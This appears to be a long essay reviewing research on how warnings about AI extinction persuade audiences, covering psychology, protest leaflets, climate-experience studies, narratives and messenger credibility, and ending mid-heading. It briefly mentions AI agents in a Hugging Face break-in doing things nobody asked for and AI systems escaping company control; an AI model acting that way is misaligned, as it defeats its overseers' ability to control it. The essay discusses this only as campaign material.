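The *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, is one of several ideas in psychology that resemble experiential commensurability. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot. People who remember his story may think such deaths are more common than they are. A memorable example can have this effect even on people who have no children and have never used a chatbot, whereas commensurability requires a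 message that fits the audience's own lives.

The *self-reference effect* is that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. The effect concerns memory, and a person can remember a claim well and still reject it. *Psychological distance* is how far away an event feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. Experience usually reduces this distance, but a forecast that the event will happen in one's own town next week can reduce it too.

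These ideas lead to different predictions about a combined warning. If availability drives the response, hearing many deepfake stories could raise a listener's estimate of the risk of AI disasters in general, including extinction, because examples of AI going wrong come to mind quickly. That would be a loose form of carry-over. If commensurability matters instead, the listener recognizes the deepfake from experience but finds extinction as strange as before.

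### Three pairs of harms

Deepfakes and extinction are the worst-fitting pair. A woman who finds her face on a pornographic image learns from experience that a man wanted to humiliate her, that a tool made it easy, and perhaps that the website wouldn't take the picture down. The usual extinction story doesn't involve anyone like that man. Her helplessness against a technology company does fit the story, but it doesn't show her what it would be like for a system to escape that company.

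*A child's chatbot dependence and loss of control* are a closer match. The parent has watched a machine gain more influence over a child than the family has, purely by talking, which fits Hinton's point that an AI could do great harm just by talking to people. But the extinction argument is about people losing control of the AI. Here the parent has lost control of the child, while the company can still change the chatbot or switch it off. Trippenbach and colleagues blame the damage on chatbots that companies optimize for engagement, so on their account the product is doing what its owner wants.

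*A lost job and human disempowerment* match best. Disempowerment means that people in general lose the power to decide what happens to them, because AI does the work and makes the decisions. A layoff is a small part of that. People in the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe talked about respect and being replaceable, as well as having work at all, which makes their worry even closer to disempowerment.

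Even this pair has two problems. Disempowerment doesn't have to kill anyone, so a listener who comes to believe in it would still need to be persuaded of extinction. The focus group participants also rarely saw the risk to their own job as political, though they cared deeply about jobs. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. People who don't connect that risk with labor law probably won't connect it with superintelligence without a lot of help.

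The word "familiar" also overstates people's experience of some of these harms. In a survey that the same team ran in five countries in June 2025, 69% of parents worried about their child developing a romantic relationship with an AI. Presumably far fewer had seen it happen. Much of the audience for a combined warning knows about both the present harm and extinction from the news. For those people, the present harm may have an advantage because it comes to mind more easily, rather than because they have experienced it.

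### What protesters remembered from the leaflet

Ketelaars tested the condition on more than 5,000 protesters at 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain between 2009 and 2012. She and her colleagues split the organizers' leaflets into 583 claims and coded whether each problem or remedy affected people's daily lives. They then used open questions to ask protesters why they had come, who was to blame and what should be done, and counted how many repeated each claim in their own words.

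After she allowed for other differences, an average of 13% of protesters mentioned a claim if it was about daily life, compared with 7% for other claims. Whom or what the organizers blamed mattered more. When they blamed a particular person, party or organization, 35% of protesters did too, compared with 13% when they blamed something abstract such as "the economic system." This may help explain why a march against superintelligence ends up focusing on billionaires.

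Many of the leaflets she studied combined everyday claims with abstract ones, so they also offer evidence on whether familiarity passes from one claim to another. At two Dutch student protests, organizers complained that studying would cost more and also argued that education drives the economy. On average, 3.2% of the marchers mentioned the economic claims, compared with 11.4% for the other claims. The students had good reason to accept an argument for funding their own universities, and it appeared on the same leaflets as the complaint about costs, but few of them repeated it.

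Each additional claim on a leaflet also reduced mentions of any one claim by about 4.5%, so ten more would cut them by over a third. Some of this drop is bound to happen when people write short answers. Still, a campaigner who adds deepfakes, electricity bills and stolen artwork to an extinction warning should expect fewer people to mention extinction afterwards.

Ketelaars surveyed only people at fairly large demonstrations, and only once, so she can't tell whether the leaflets persuaded them or they already agreed. She also measured the reasons people gave, and a student may well believe that education drives the economy without writing it down. Her results are good evidence that everyday claims motivate people more, but weaker evidence about what people believe.

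### The three barriers to extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages have failed to produce a mass movement partly because of three psychological barriers. They accept that the risk is real and want to reduce it, which makes their criticism more interesting than a sceptic's. Their arguments for the three barriers vary widely in quality.

The first is that people avoid thinking about death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing worldview. They conclude that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a message like Yudkowsky and Soares's title.

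The research behind this barrier has not replicated well. In a standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, both groups answer questions meant to show whether the first group has become more defensive. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories tried to repeat a classic result of this kind with 2,220 people. They planned to test whether help from the original researchers made a replication more likely to succeed, but couldn't tell, because the effect failed to appear with or without that help. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports another set of failed replications. *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a blog post on Replication Index, suggests that a review of more than 800 studies may discredit the theory, though that is the blogger's judgment.

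One step of the theory has held up. Rife (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, describes 22 laboratories in 11 countries that primed thoughts of death in a study of 3,447 people. So a warning about extinction can probably make people think about dying. It's doubtful that they then retreat into their worldview. Even if they did, they might not reject the warning, since a person whose worldview included a low opinion of Silicon Valley might embrace it. Fear of death also can't easily explain why, in the team's own message test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction did better than warnings about extinction.

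The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months doubles six times in two years and ends up 64 times as large. Someone who extends the first four months in a straight line expects it to be only 7 times as large. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, even highly educated people who know about the bias make this mistake, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic to them.

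The bias may well exist, but it doesn't explain why people doubt that AI will cause extinction. It would make them expect superintelligence too late, and a person can still believe that AI will kill everyone in 2090. If job losses grow along with the technology, the bias should lead people to underestimate those too, yet jobs are among the things people worry about most. A bias that applies to both messages can't explain why one does better. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on the bias in general, but applying it to belief in AI extinction is their own inference.

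The third barrier, a lack of personal reference points, is the strongest, and it's close to Snow and Benford's condition of experiential commensurability. Nobody knows anyone who was killed by nanomachines, so accepting such a scenario feels like a leap of faith. Ketelaars's findings on protesters support the general idea that people adopt ideas they can connect with their own lives. But a campaigner would want to know whether people forget the extinction claim or think it false, because repetition might help them remember it without convincing them.

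### The Day After and the bombed cities

Nuclear war is the obvious counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack on the United States, dramatized something no viewer had lived through, and Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with affecting public opinion and policy. They reply in a footnote that nuclear destruction was not remote from people's experience in 1983. Two cities had been destroyed, schoolchildren had seen the pictures, and millions of people remembered the Second World War and its firebombed cities. People with those memories had also built the earlier movement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

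This reply is about half right. Hiroshima showed that one bomb could destroy a city, and nothing that AI has done settles a comparable question. But the reply uses the idea of personal experience very loosely. Most Americans who watched this American film had never been near a bombed city. They knew Hiroshima from photographs, which gave them evidence and a memorable example. If photographs count as a personal reference point, then footage of an AI disaster on another continent would count too, and the barrier is much lower than Trippenbach and colleagues say.

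The nuclear case also shows how familiarity with one harm can help people imagine another that nobody has experienced. Nobody had seen a war with thousands of warheads, but people could picture the destruction of one city repeated many times, because the same weapon would cause both. Layoffs have a somewhat similar relation to disempowerment, but extinction isn't a larger version of the harm deepfakes do.

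### Floods, heat waves and belief in climate change

Living through a disaster changes how people see that kind of disaster. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) summarizes studies in which Californians became more realistic about their own vulnerability after the earthquakes of 1989 and 1994, and in which students who had been through a bad event felt more vulnerable to it. Carry-over requires more than this, because experience of one harm would have to strengthen belief in a different and much larger one.

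Extreme weather is the closest natural test of whether feeling one harm makes a distant one easier to believe. People feel floods and heat waves directly, while climate change as a whole is distant and some people doubt it. If the effect exists, people who have suffered extreme weather should believe in climate change more than people who haven't.

People's experience of climate change is only weakly related to how they perceive it. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change perception* (Xia, Ye and colleagues, 2022) pooled 302 results from 70 articles, covering about 350,000 people. It found a correlation of 0.098, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that experience accounts for about 1% of the differences in perception among people. Even this may be too high, because there were signs that studies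 with weak results had gone unpublished, and other ways of pooling the results gave correlations of 0.05 or 0.06. *Local warming is real*, a smaller analysis of 17 papers, found that each extra degree Celsius of local temperature raised worry about climate change by 1.2%.

The correlation was higher in studies that asked people what they had experienced than in studies of people whom a disaster had hit. We would expect this if belief partly shapes what people report, with those who already believe in climate change quicker to call a hot week a heat wave. *The role of personal experience and prior beliefs* (Sambrook, Konstantinidis and Russell, 2021), a review that found the evidence limited and sometimes contradictory, also stresses that existing beliefs shape how people experience the weather.

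A large recent survey seems to give better support for carry-over from experience to concern. Fabian Dablander of the University of Amsterdam used answers from more than 128,000 people in 142 countries. Those who had lived through a climate-related hazard were significantly more likely to call climate change a very serious threat, The University Network reported in *Extreme Weather Shaping Global Views on Climate Change*. But people reported their own experience, so here too concern may have influenced the experience they reported. Experience and concern also don't match closely by region. Oceania had the largest share of people who had been through a hazard, over four in ten, but South Americans were the most likely to see a very serious threat, according to the university's summary, *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (2025).

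Support for climate policies seems to be tied more closely to whether people blame climate change for extreme weather than to how exposed their country is to it. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries. For five of seven kinds of extreme weather, living in a more exposed country did not predict support, and the two exceptions disappeared with further controls. Believing that climate change had made the weather worse did predict support. The study measured exposure by country, so it couldn't tell who had personally been flooded. But it cites a British study in which people who had been through a flood saw climate change as more of a threat only if they blamed the flood on climate change.

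Campaigners can supply that connection. Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather*, ran an experiment with 10,813 people in India, Britain and the United States. Some read a paragraph about heat waves and floods that ended with an extra sentence, in which scientists said that climate change had made one of the two at least three times (or 200%) more likely in 2023. These messages raised by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points the share of people who thought climate change had made extreme weather more likely, a modest gain given that participants had just read the answer. The effect also carried over slightly, as a sentence about floods changed beliefs about heat waves too, and general worry about climate change rose. Support for policy moved little.

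Political loyalty limits the effect of even very direct experience. Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026), in their review *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, find little sign that extreme weather overrides it. After a hurricane in North Carolina, the Republicans it had hit moved closer to Democrats on average, but the most committed partisans became more sceptical. Experience can also lead people to look for ways to cope. Chinese internet users who had been through abnormal heat searched for ways to adapt to it, not ways to limit climate change. A parent who has had a bad experience with a chatbot may similarly look for parental controls.

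This evidence is discouraging for the idea that experience with deepfakes makes AI extinction claims more credible, because extreme weather should be an easier case. Flooding is one effect of climate change, and scientists can estimate how much more likely climate change made a particular flood. Nobody can make such an estimate for a deepfake and the race to superintelligence. However, opinions about AI extinction may change more easily because they are newer, whereas political parties have fought over climate change for decades and many people's opinions on it are now firm.

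### Making a distant risk feel close

Campaigners could also try to make extinction feel familiar without relying on a present harm. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that might do this. Participants told an AI system about their lives, then spent six or seven minutes writing a story with it in which a distant event happened to them. In the stories from one experiment (1,007 people), cuts to science funding left the participant waiting 14 months for a specialist. In those from the other (894 people), a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day. Other participants read an expert's story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

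People who wrote the story felt closer to both risks than people who read the expert's, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the readers did. Compared with the readers, writers' attitudes to policy moved by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding, where they did not differ reliably from those of people who had written about something unrelated. So feeling closer to a risk doesn't necessarily change someone's mind about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the satellite story did more because people had no settled opinions about satellites, which fits the idea that attitudes to newer topics change more easily, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

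Specific details made the stories easier to picture but also easier to reject. The 14-month wait in the science story was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints from participants. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable," an objection that stories about nanomachines may also face. Such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, yet attitudes moved most there, so a story can apparently seem far-fetched to some people and still shift attitudes on average. Some writers also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy, much like the workers who think about retraining rather than politics.

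Vivid stories can raise concern about harms that nobody has experienced. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about an AI harm, such as a deepfake or a dangerous chatbot. Every story raised concern about AI risks, and stories about one identifiable victim raised it slightly more than stories built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only one set in an imagined future. The others came from news reports. This result counts against a strict version of the third barrier, though poisoning one person is a much smaller harm than extinction, and the experiment didn't measure belief in extinction.

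It isn't obvious how to adapt any of these methods to the full extinction claim. The satellite story worked partly because participants discovered how much of an ordinary day, including paying by card, depended on satellites, and could imagine coping without them. A story set the day after extinction has no character to follow. A campaigner would have to set it earlier, in the years when AI systems are taking over decisions and the narrator finds that nobody at the bank, the hospital or the ministry can overrule them.

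## Narrative fidelity: the stories each claim fits

According to Polletta and Chen, in *Narrative and Social Movements*, people compare every new story with stories they already know. If it strays too far from the familiar ones, they find it strange, don't believe it, or hear it as a version of something they know, whatever the speaker said. Narrative fidelity, a frame's fit with its audience's culture, therefore affects both whether people believe a warning and what they think the warning is.

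A claim can fit a familiar story without being empirically credible, and the reverse is also possible. In the 1980s, plaintiffs in American sex discrimination cases brought statistics on long-standing gaps in hiring and promotion. The judge in a case against the retailer Sears wanted witnesses who could say that the company had frustrated their "childhood dreams of becoming commission sellers," which hardly anyone has. The plaintiffs had evidence, but it didn't fit the only kind of discrimination story the judge recognized. Advocates of welfare reform in the 1990s had the opposite advantage. They claimed that government help was making people poor. Polletta and Chen consider this a surprising argument, but it sounded sensible to Americans who had heard many stories about addiction and thought of dependence as a character flaw.

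The two claims in a combined AI warning fit different stories, and each story makes some things easy to believe and others ridiculous.

### The company that profits while others are hurt

Present harms fit a story that most adults know from tobacco and, more recently, social media. A company sells something harmful, finds out, and keeps selling it because it is profitable. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They feared that the government would act on new scientific findings about smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became their standard answer.

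People who know this story don't need much persuading that a chatbot company would put a teenager's screen time ahead of the teenager's wellbeing, because both the motive and the victim are familiar.

The same story can make the extinction claim sound silly. Cigarette companies played down the danger of their product, while some of the people building AI say that theirs could kill everyone. Kayser-Bril argues that the AI industry has replaced the tactic of sowing doubt with a flood of possible future risks. A listener who expects companies to hide dangers may well suspect that a danger they advertise is a distraction or a sales pitch. The tobacco story also has no place for a product with goals of its own, so blaming the AI sounds like a guilty company's excuse.

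### The machine that turns on its maker

The extinction claim fits a much older story, in which someone builds a creature or a machine and loses control of it. *Great Expectations*, a study of what people expect from social robots, uses the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that robots will replace or dominate humans. It adds that evil robots are more popular in Western fiction than in Japanese fiction, where robots may also fight for good. The extinction claim might therefore sound less familiar to Japanese audiences than to Western ones.

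Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, examined how people use this story. They interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, none of whom studied science or engineering. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. One student thought *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it.

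Thanks to the films, these students could easily picture a machine uprising, and about a third of them just named a title and assumed the interviewer would understand. Few expected an uprising to happen. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought the films contained some truth but hugely exaggerated it, and they typically put the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. So if a campaigner told them that AI could kill everyone within ten years, they would recognize the story but find the date absurd.

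Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. Their interviews didn't test this inference, but campaigners have long suspected the same. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it." Trippenbach and colleagues worry that Hollywood makes people think of an AI takeover as a matter for superhero villains rather than legislators. Even among the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in the early 2020s, almost all thought that superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality.

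By the second round of interviews in Budapest, many students had used ChatGPT and relied less on films when they thought about AI. Some thought the films were partly confirmed because ChatGPT could already hold a conversation, while others thought that using it had shown how much the films exaggerate. Carry-over might therefore work on some people and backfire on others who have had the same experience.

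### The prophecy of the end of the world

The extinction claim also resembles religious prophecy. An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares AI narratives with Jewish and Christian writing about the end times, in which upheaval comes before a new Eden. Some AI warnings also include both disaster and a possible paradise. The Team Human petition, for example, includes the hope that AI could be the best thing that ever happens to humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, describe no paradise that would follow if anyone builds superintelligence.

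A story of prophecy makes it plausible that a few people have seen something everyone else has missed, and that little time is left. It also makes those people easy to mock. In *The end is nigh*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the journalist James Ball (2025) begins by observing that people who scream that the sky is falling can usually be ignored, though he allows that Yudkowsky "is not most people." The headline writers were harsher, calling the book partly "third-rate sci-fi."

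The mockery rests on a reasonable argument: people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. But the record would contain only failures whether the risk was tiny or enormous, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. These failures do show that prophets are often overconfident, which is a good reason to examine their arguments rather than skip them.

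### Whether films raise or lower belief

Nobody seems to have measured whether watching a film like *The Terminator* changes belief in AI extinction. The closest experiment, which the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young described in Good Authority, is about autonomous weapons. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Half were asked which science fiction films and shows they had seen, then about the weapons, and the other half got the questions in the reverse order. Being reminded of the films first made no significant difference overall, and neither did the phrase "killer robots." People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first.

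In another piece, Carpenter reported that support for the idea of a campaign to ban the weapons also stayed the same whether or not the campaign's name mentioned killer robots. She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves, whatever anyone calls them.

With about 500 people in each half, the survey could easily have missed a shift of four or five percentage points. Opposing robot soldiers is also very different from believing that AI will exterminate humanity. Still, if calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" hardly changes what people think of them, campaigners may be worrying too much about the pictures newspapers put beside their articles.

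Other studies report correlations, which are harder to interpret. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. Those who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically were more likely to see AI as an apocalyptic robot or a potential emotional partner than as something that takes jobs or carries out surveillance. If films caused this, they would be drawing attention to extinction and away from present harms. But people who already expect a robot apocalypse would also be more likely to call films about one realistic.

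*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* found in 2010 that people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. Some participants came from a London film event, and people who like robots presumably choose to watch films about them.

Films could also change what people are willing to do without changing what they believe. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments weren't about AI, and campaigns for a pause shouldn't want that effect.

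A little evidence suggests that a direct argument can overcome the association with films. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Among those who knew little about it beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. But Soares is not a neutral investigator, the attendees had chosen to come, and their median estimate was already 50% before anyone spoke.

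### Ball's argument that the industry wrote the story

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay in the British magazine Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of AI doom on everyone else. He wrote it after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and posted that AI companies were "gambling with our lives," which set off weeks of alarmed coverage. Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly questioned where such claims come from.

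In Ball's account, the technology companies exploited a long history of tales about intelligent machines. They added a myth about brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and a story in which technical progress is as inevitable as a law of nature. On this view, AI seems dangerous because its makers are so clever. Ball thinks the real counter-argument is about this framing, not about probabilities.

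This explains fairly convincingly why the extinction claim gets such a respectful hearing. Ball recalls that when Hinton went on the BBC and defended Hubinger's estimate of the odds, the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." An audience that admires lone geniuses will listen to one who regrets his work. But we can't tell whether a claim is true from why people believe it, and companies can spread a true story for selfish reasons.

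Ball's own history of the idea also gives people who hold the extinction claim a reply, which is that the AI industry did not invent the story. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man ran an AI company. But people who hold the claim also have a difficulty, because Yudkowsky, who was among the first to take superintelligent AI seriously, helped the industry get started. According to James Ball's review, he played a part in introducing the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder.

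Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about training is a better answer. If engineers can't tell what goals a system has picked up, that problem remains whether or not executives find it flattering. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) complains that critics of superintelligence often attack film plots and mistake them for the scientific hypothesis. Philip Ball may be making a subtler mistake when he treats the story's usefulness to the industry as a reason to doubt it.

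Coxon believes the extinction claim and also blames the industry. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence," he wrote, portraying the companies as reckless rather than brilliant. Ball could reply that reckless companies can still be brilliant, but it would be strange for an industry to want people to hear that its companies are about to get everyone killed.

### Moving extinction into the negligence story

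Coxon's post presents extinction as the same kind of story as tobacco, in which the villain is a company that takes risks with other people's lives and the machine barely appears. A combined warning can develop this story more fully by starting with a company that let strangers digitally undress women in photographs or kept a lonely teenager talking, then describing the same kind of company racing to build something it won't be able to control. Listeners can then start by imagining a business behaving the way they already think businesses behave, instead of an evil robot.

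The best case for pairing extinction claims with present harms is that audiences can recognize from the present harm which story they are in. This case doesn't depend on whether deepfakes are evidence for extinction.

Science fiction has already combined the guilty company and the dangerous machine in one story. Western Sydney University's *From HAL 9000 to M3GAN* describes how the android Ash in *Alien* (1979) passes for a human crew member while following a program that puts corporate interests above human life. But Ash obeys the company, whereas the extinction claim requires a company that is to blame and a machine that has stopped obeying it. Listeners may find it hard to accept both. If they focus on the company's guilt, they see the AI as one more harmful product, while a focus on the machine's rebellion leads them back to the story of *The Terminator* and makes the company look like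 a fellow victim.

Polletta and Chen describe a similar difficulty in American courts. Women who killed abusive partners could plead self-defense, but in the early 1990s only a quarter of those who did were acquitted. Appeal courts overturned 40% of the convictions, compared with 8.5% in other homicide cases, which suggests that the law was less of an obstacle than the people applying it. Judges and jurors knew stories about helpless victims and about people who act rationally, but they struggled to see one woman as both. They doubted that a composed woman was a victim, or that a desperate one had made a reasonable decision.

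Campaigners in Maryland overcame this with a film. In it, four women in prison for homicide began with the accounts of abuse that viewers expected. Halfway through, the film became a story about how each woman discovered that she wanted to live. After seeing it, the governor supported the cause and publicly described such women as both victimized and rational. Polletta and Chen advise activists to draw the audience in with something familiar and then tell them something unexpected.

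An AI campaign could follow that advice by telling the story of the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved both a company that failed to contain its test and agents that did something no one had asked for. A list of grievances with extinction at the end is less promising. The research that Polletta and Chen review found that stories lose their effect when the message is too explicit, and that readers absorbed in a story notice fewer details that seem false. A list doesn't absorb readers, so it lacks that advantage. Without a plot that leads from the grievances to extinction, listeners can easily take "gambling with our lives" as something people say about any careless company.

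### How negligence stories end

Extinction fits poorly into a story about corporate negligence, because such stories usually end in liability and repair, and neither is possible after extinction. In the usual story, someone sues, the company pays, and perhaps it changes the product. The big American tobacco companies, for example, eventually paid enormous settlements and went on selling cigarettes. Lawsuits over deepfakes and chatbots that harm children could end in a similar way.

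The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent extinction either. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company can't pay more than it's worth, so its expected bill is at most $10 billion. If the disaster would kill everyone, the expected bill is zero, because nobody would be left to sue. A listener who accepts the negligence story can sensibly ask for tougher liability law, but that remedy is nearly useless against extinction.

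Negligence also means a failure to take reasonable care, so the story implies that a more careful company would have been fine. Some people who make the extinction claim might accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares can't, because the "anyone" in their title includes careful companies. They want readers to oppose anyone building superintelligence by present methods, but people who think of AI as the new tobacco may just look for a more responsible company.

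Some stories of this kind do end in prevention. Governments demanded much stricter testing before a medicine could go on sale, but only after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. A better model for the extinction claim would be a fight that people win before anything goes wrong, like the one over the Bavarian reprocessing plant, which its backers abandoned in 1989 before it opened. Few people outside Germany remember that fight, and it would be hard to make a good film about a plant that never opened.

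## Messenger credibility: who gives the warning and how they behave

Hardly anyone can check whether a future AI would escape human control, so people who hear the extinction claim must judge it largely by who is making it. Peace groups of the 1980s had the same difficulty with nuclear strategy, so they featured former defense insiders as speakers. Besides Ellsberg, Benford named Admiral Eugene Carroll and John Stockwell, a former CIA officer. If a schoolteacher said that more missiles made the country less safe, an opponent could reply that she didn't understand missiles, but that reply wouldn't work against an admiral.

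These speakers knew the subject and had broken with the institutions that once employed them, which made it hard to accuse them of protecting their careers. Messenger credibility likewise consists of perceived knowledge and perceived sincerity, and a speaker can have one without the other. Benford and Snow cite research going back to 1951 in which speakers whom people regarded as credible were generally more persuasive. But Benford recorded what the peace groups did and didn't record whether it worked, so we can't determine from his study how many people the admiral convinced.

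Audiences can't observe sincerity directly, so they judge it from conduct. Messenger credibility therefore overlaps with frame consistency. At Tiananmen Square in 1989, the student protesters behaved much as they said they would, while state officials seemed to contradict their own claims with their policies. Benford and Snow report that this contrast helped the students win over ordinary citizens quickly. An AI executive who warns of extinction and then trains a bigger model gives audiences reason to doubt the warning, because the conduct seems to contradict it.

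### What the public thinks of AI scientists

Americans doubt AI scientists' trustworthiness more than their competence. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports national surveys in which adults rated scientists from 1 to 5. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, against 3.91 for scientists in general. For trustworthiness they scored 2.97 against 3.56, a gap more than twice as large. In 2024, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists credibility slips*, 49% of respondents agreed that AI scientists are competent, but only 28% called them trustworthy and 15% said that AI scientists share their values. For scientists in general, the figures were 70%, 59% and 36%.

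Walter and colleagues found that AI scientists were rated worst on whether their work has unintended consequences. They were rated nearly as well as other scientists on whether they cut corners (2.80 against 2.91), so the distrust doesn't seem to be about sloppiness. The concern about unintended consequences should help people who make the extinction claim, because they are warning about an unintended consequence of AI work.

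The surveys asked about "AI scientists" as one group, though, which includes both Hinton, who warns about AI, and engineers who want to build it faster. People probably consider incentives when telling them apart. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that 53% of Americans think scientists give unbiased conclusions about their own area, but that many have doubts about what scientists do when a finding goes against their incentives. A researcher whose shares gain value when AI looks powerful clearly has such an incentive.

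Expertise doesn't settle much either, because the experts disagree so widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Its survey found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that the experts least familiar with those ideas worry least. The survey can't show whether knowledge leads to concern, because people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. A listener who hears two professors disagree this much will probably start to wonder what each has to gain.

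### Jacob Coxon and the people who stayed

Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic caused alarm in September 2026, had very little to gain from the company. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. His post already had more than 115 million views.

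Economists call this a costly signal, an act that a sincere person is much more likely to take than an insincere one. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited eight weeks and kept the shares too. Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers who resigned from Google over safety after years of work, presumably keeping their stock. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* also treats the lost money as a reason to take him seriously.

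He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could profit from his own warning if talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies. That motive seems far-fetched, since he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. More importantly, giving up money shows only that he believes what he wrote, and people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

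Coxon's inside knowledge was also narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. An outsider could make the same prediction. But Coxon could also report what his colleagues said privately. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers phrase things in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If they were warning about extinction to advertise their products, we would expect them to sound more frightened in public than in private. This is only one man's account, but it is useful evidence about whether his colleagues are sincere.

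Other insiders have given warnings without leaving. Hubinger posted the next day that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Hubinger leads the company's work on that problem, so he was admitting that his own team didn't have the answer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences of such fast progress, and called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention, according to RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

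Admissions like Hubinger's probably do little harm to a speaker's credibility. *No harm in being self-corrective* describes two studies in which people judged researchers who talked about their own findings. Researchers who criticized their earlier work lost no trust, but those who said they had no doubts did, and their ratings fell most on integrity and goodwill. If the same is true of forecasts, Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the odds doesn't hurt his credibility, while Yudkowsky's certainty that everyone would die may make him less believable. The comparison is loose, though, because forecasting a catastrophe is quite different from defending a research finding.

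Employees who sign an open letter, as some did with *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, give up less than Coxon did because they may keep their jobs and shares. But a company can't portray a long list of its own staff as malcontents as easily as it can one person who resigns.

Campaigners therefore have to choose between speakers with different strengths. Staff who stay know the newest systems best, but they also have salaries and shares to protect. Someone who resigns has shown more sincerity, but their knowledge starts going out of date immediately. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Bengio, a professor, have more prestige than any of them and a weaker financial motive, but neither has daily access to the work inside a leading company.

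### Executives who warn and build

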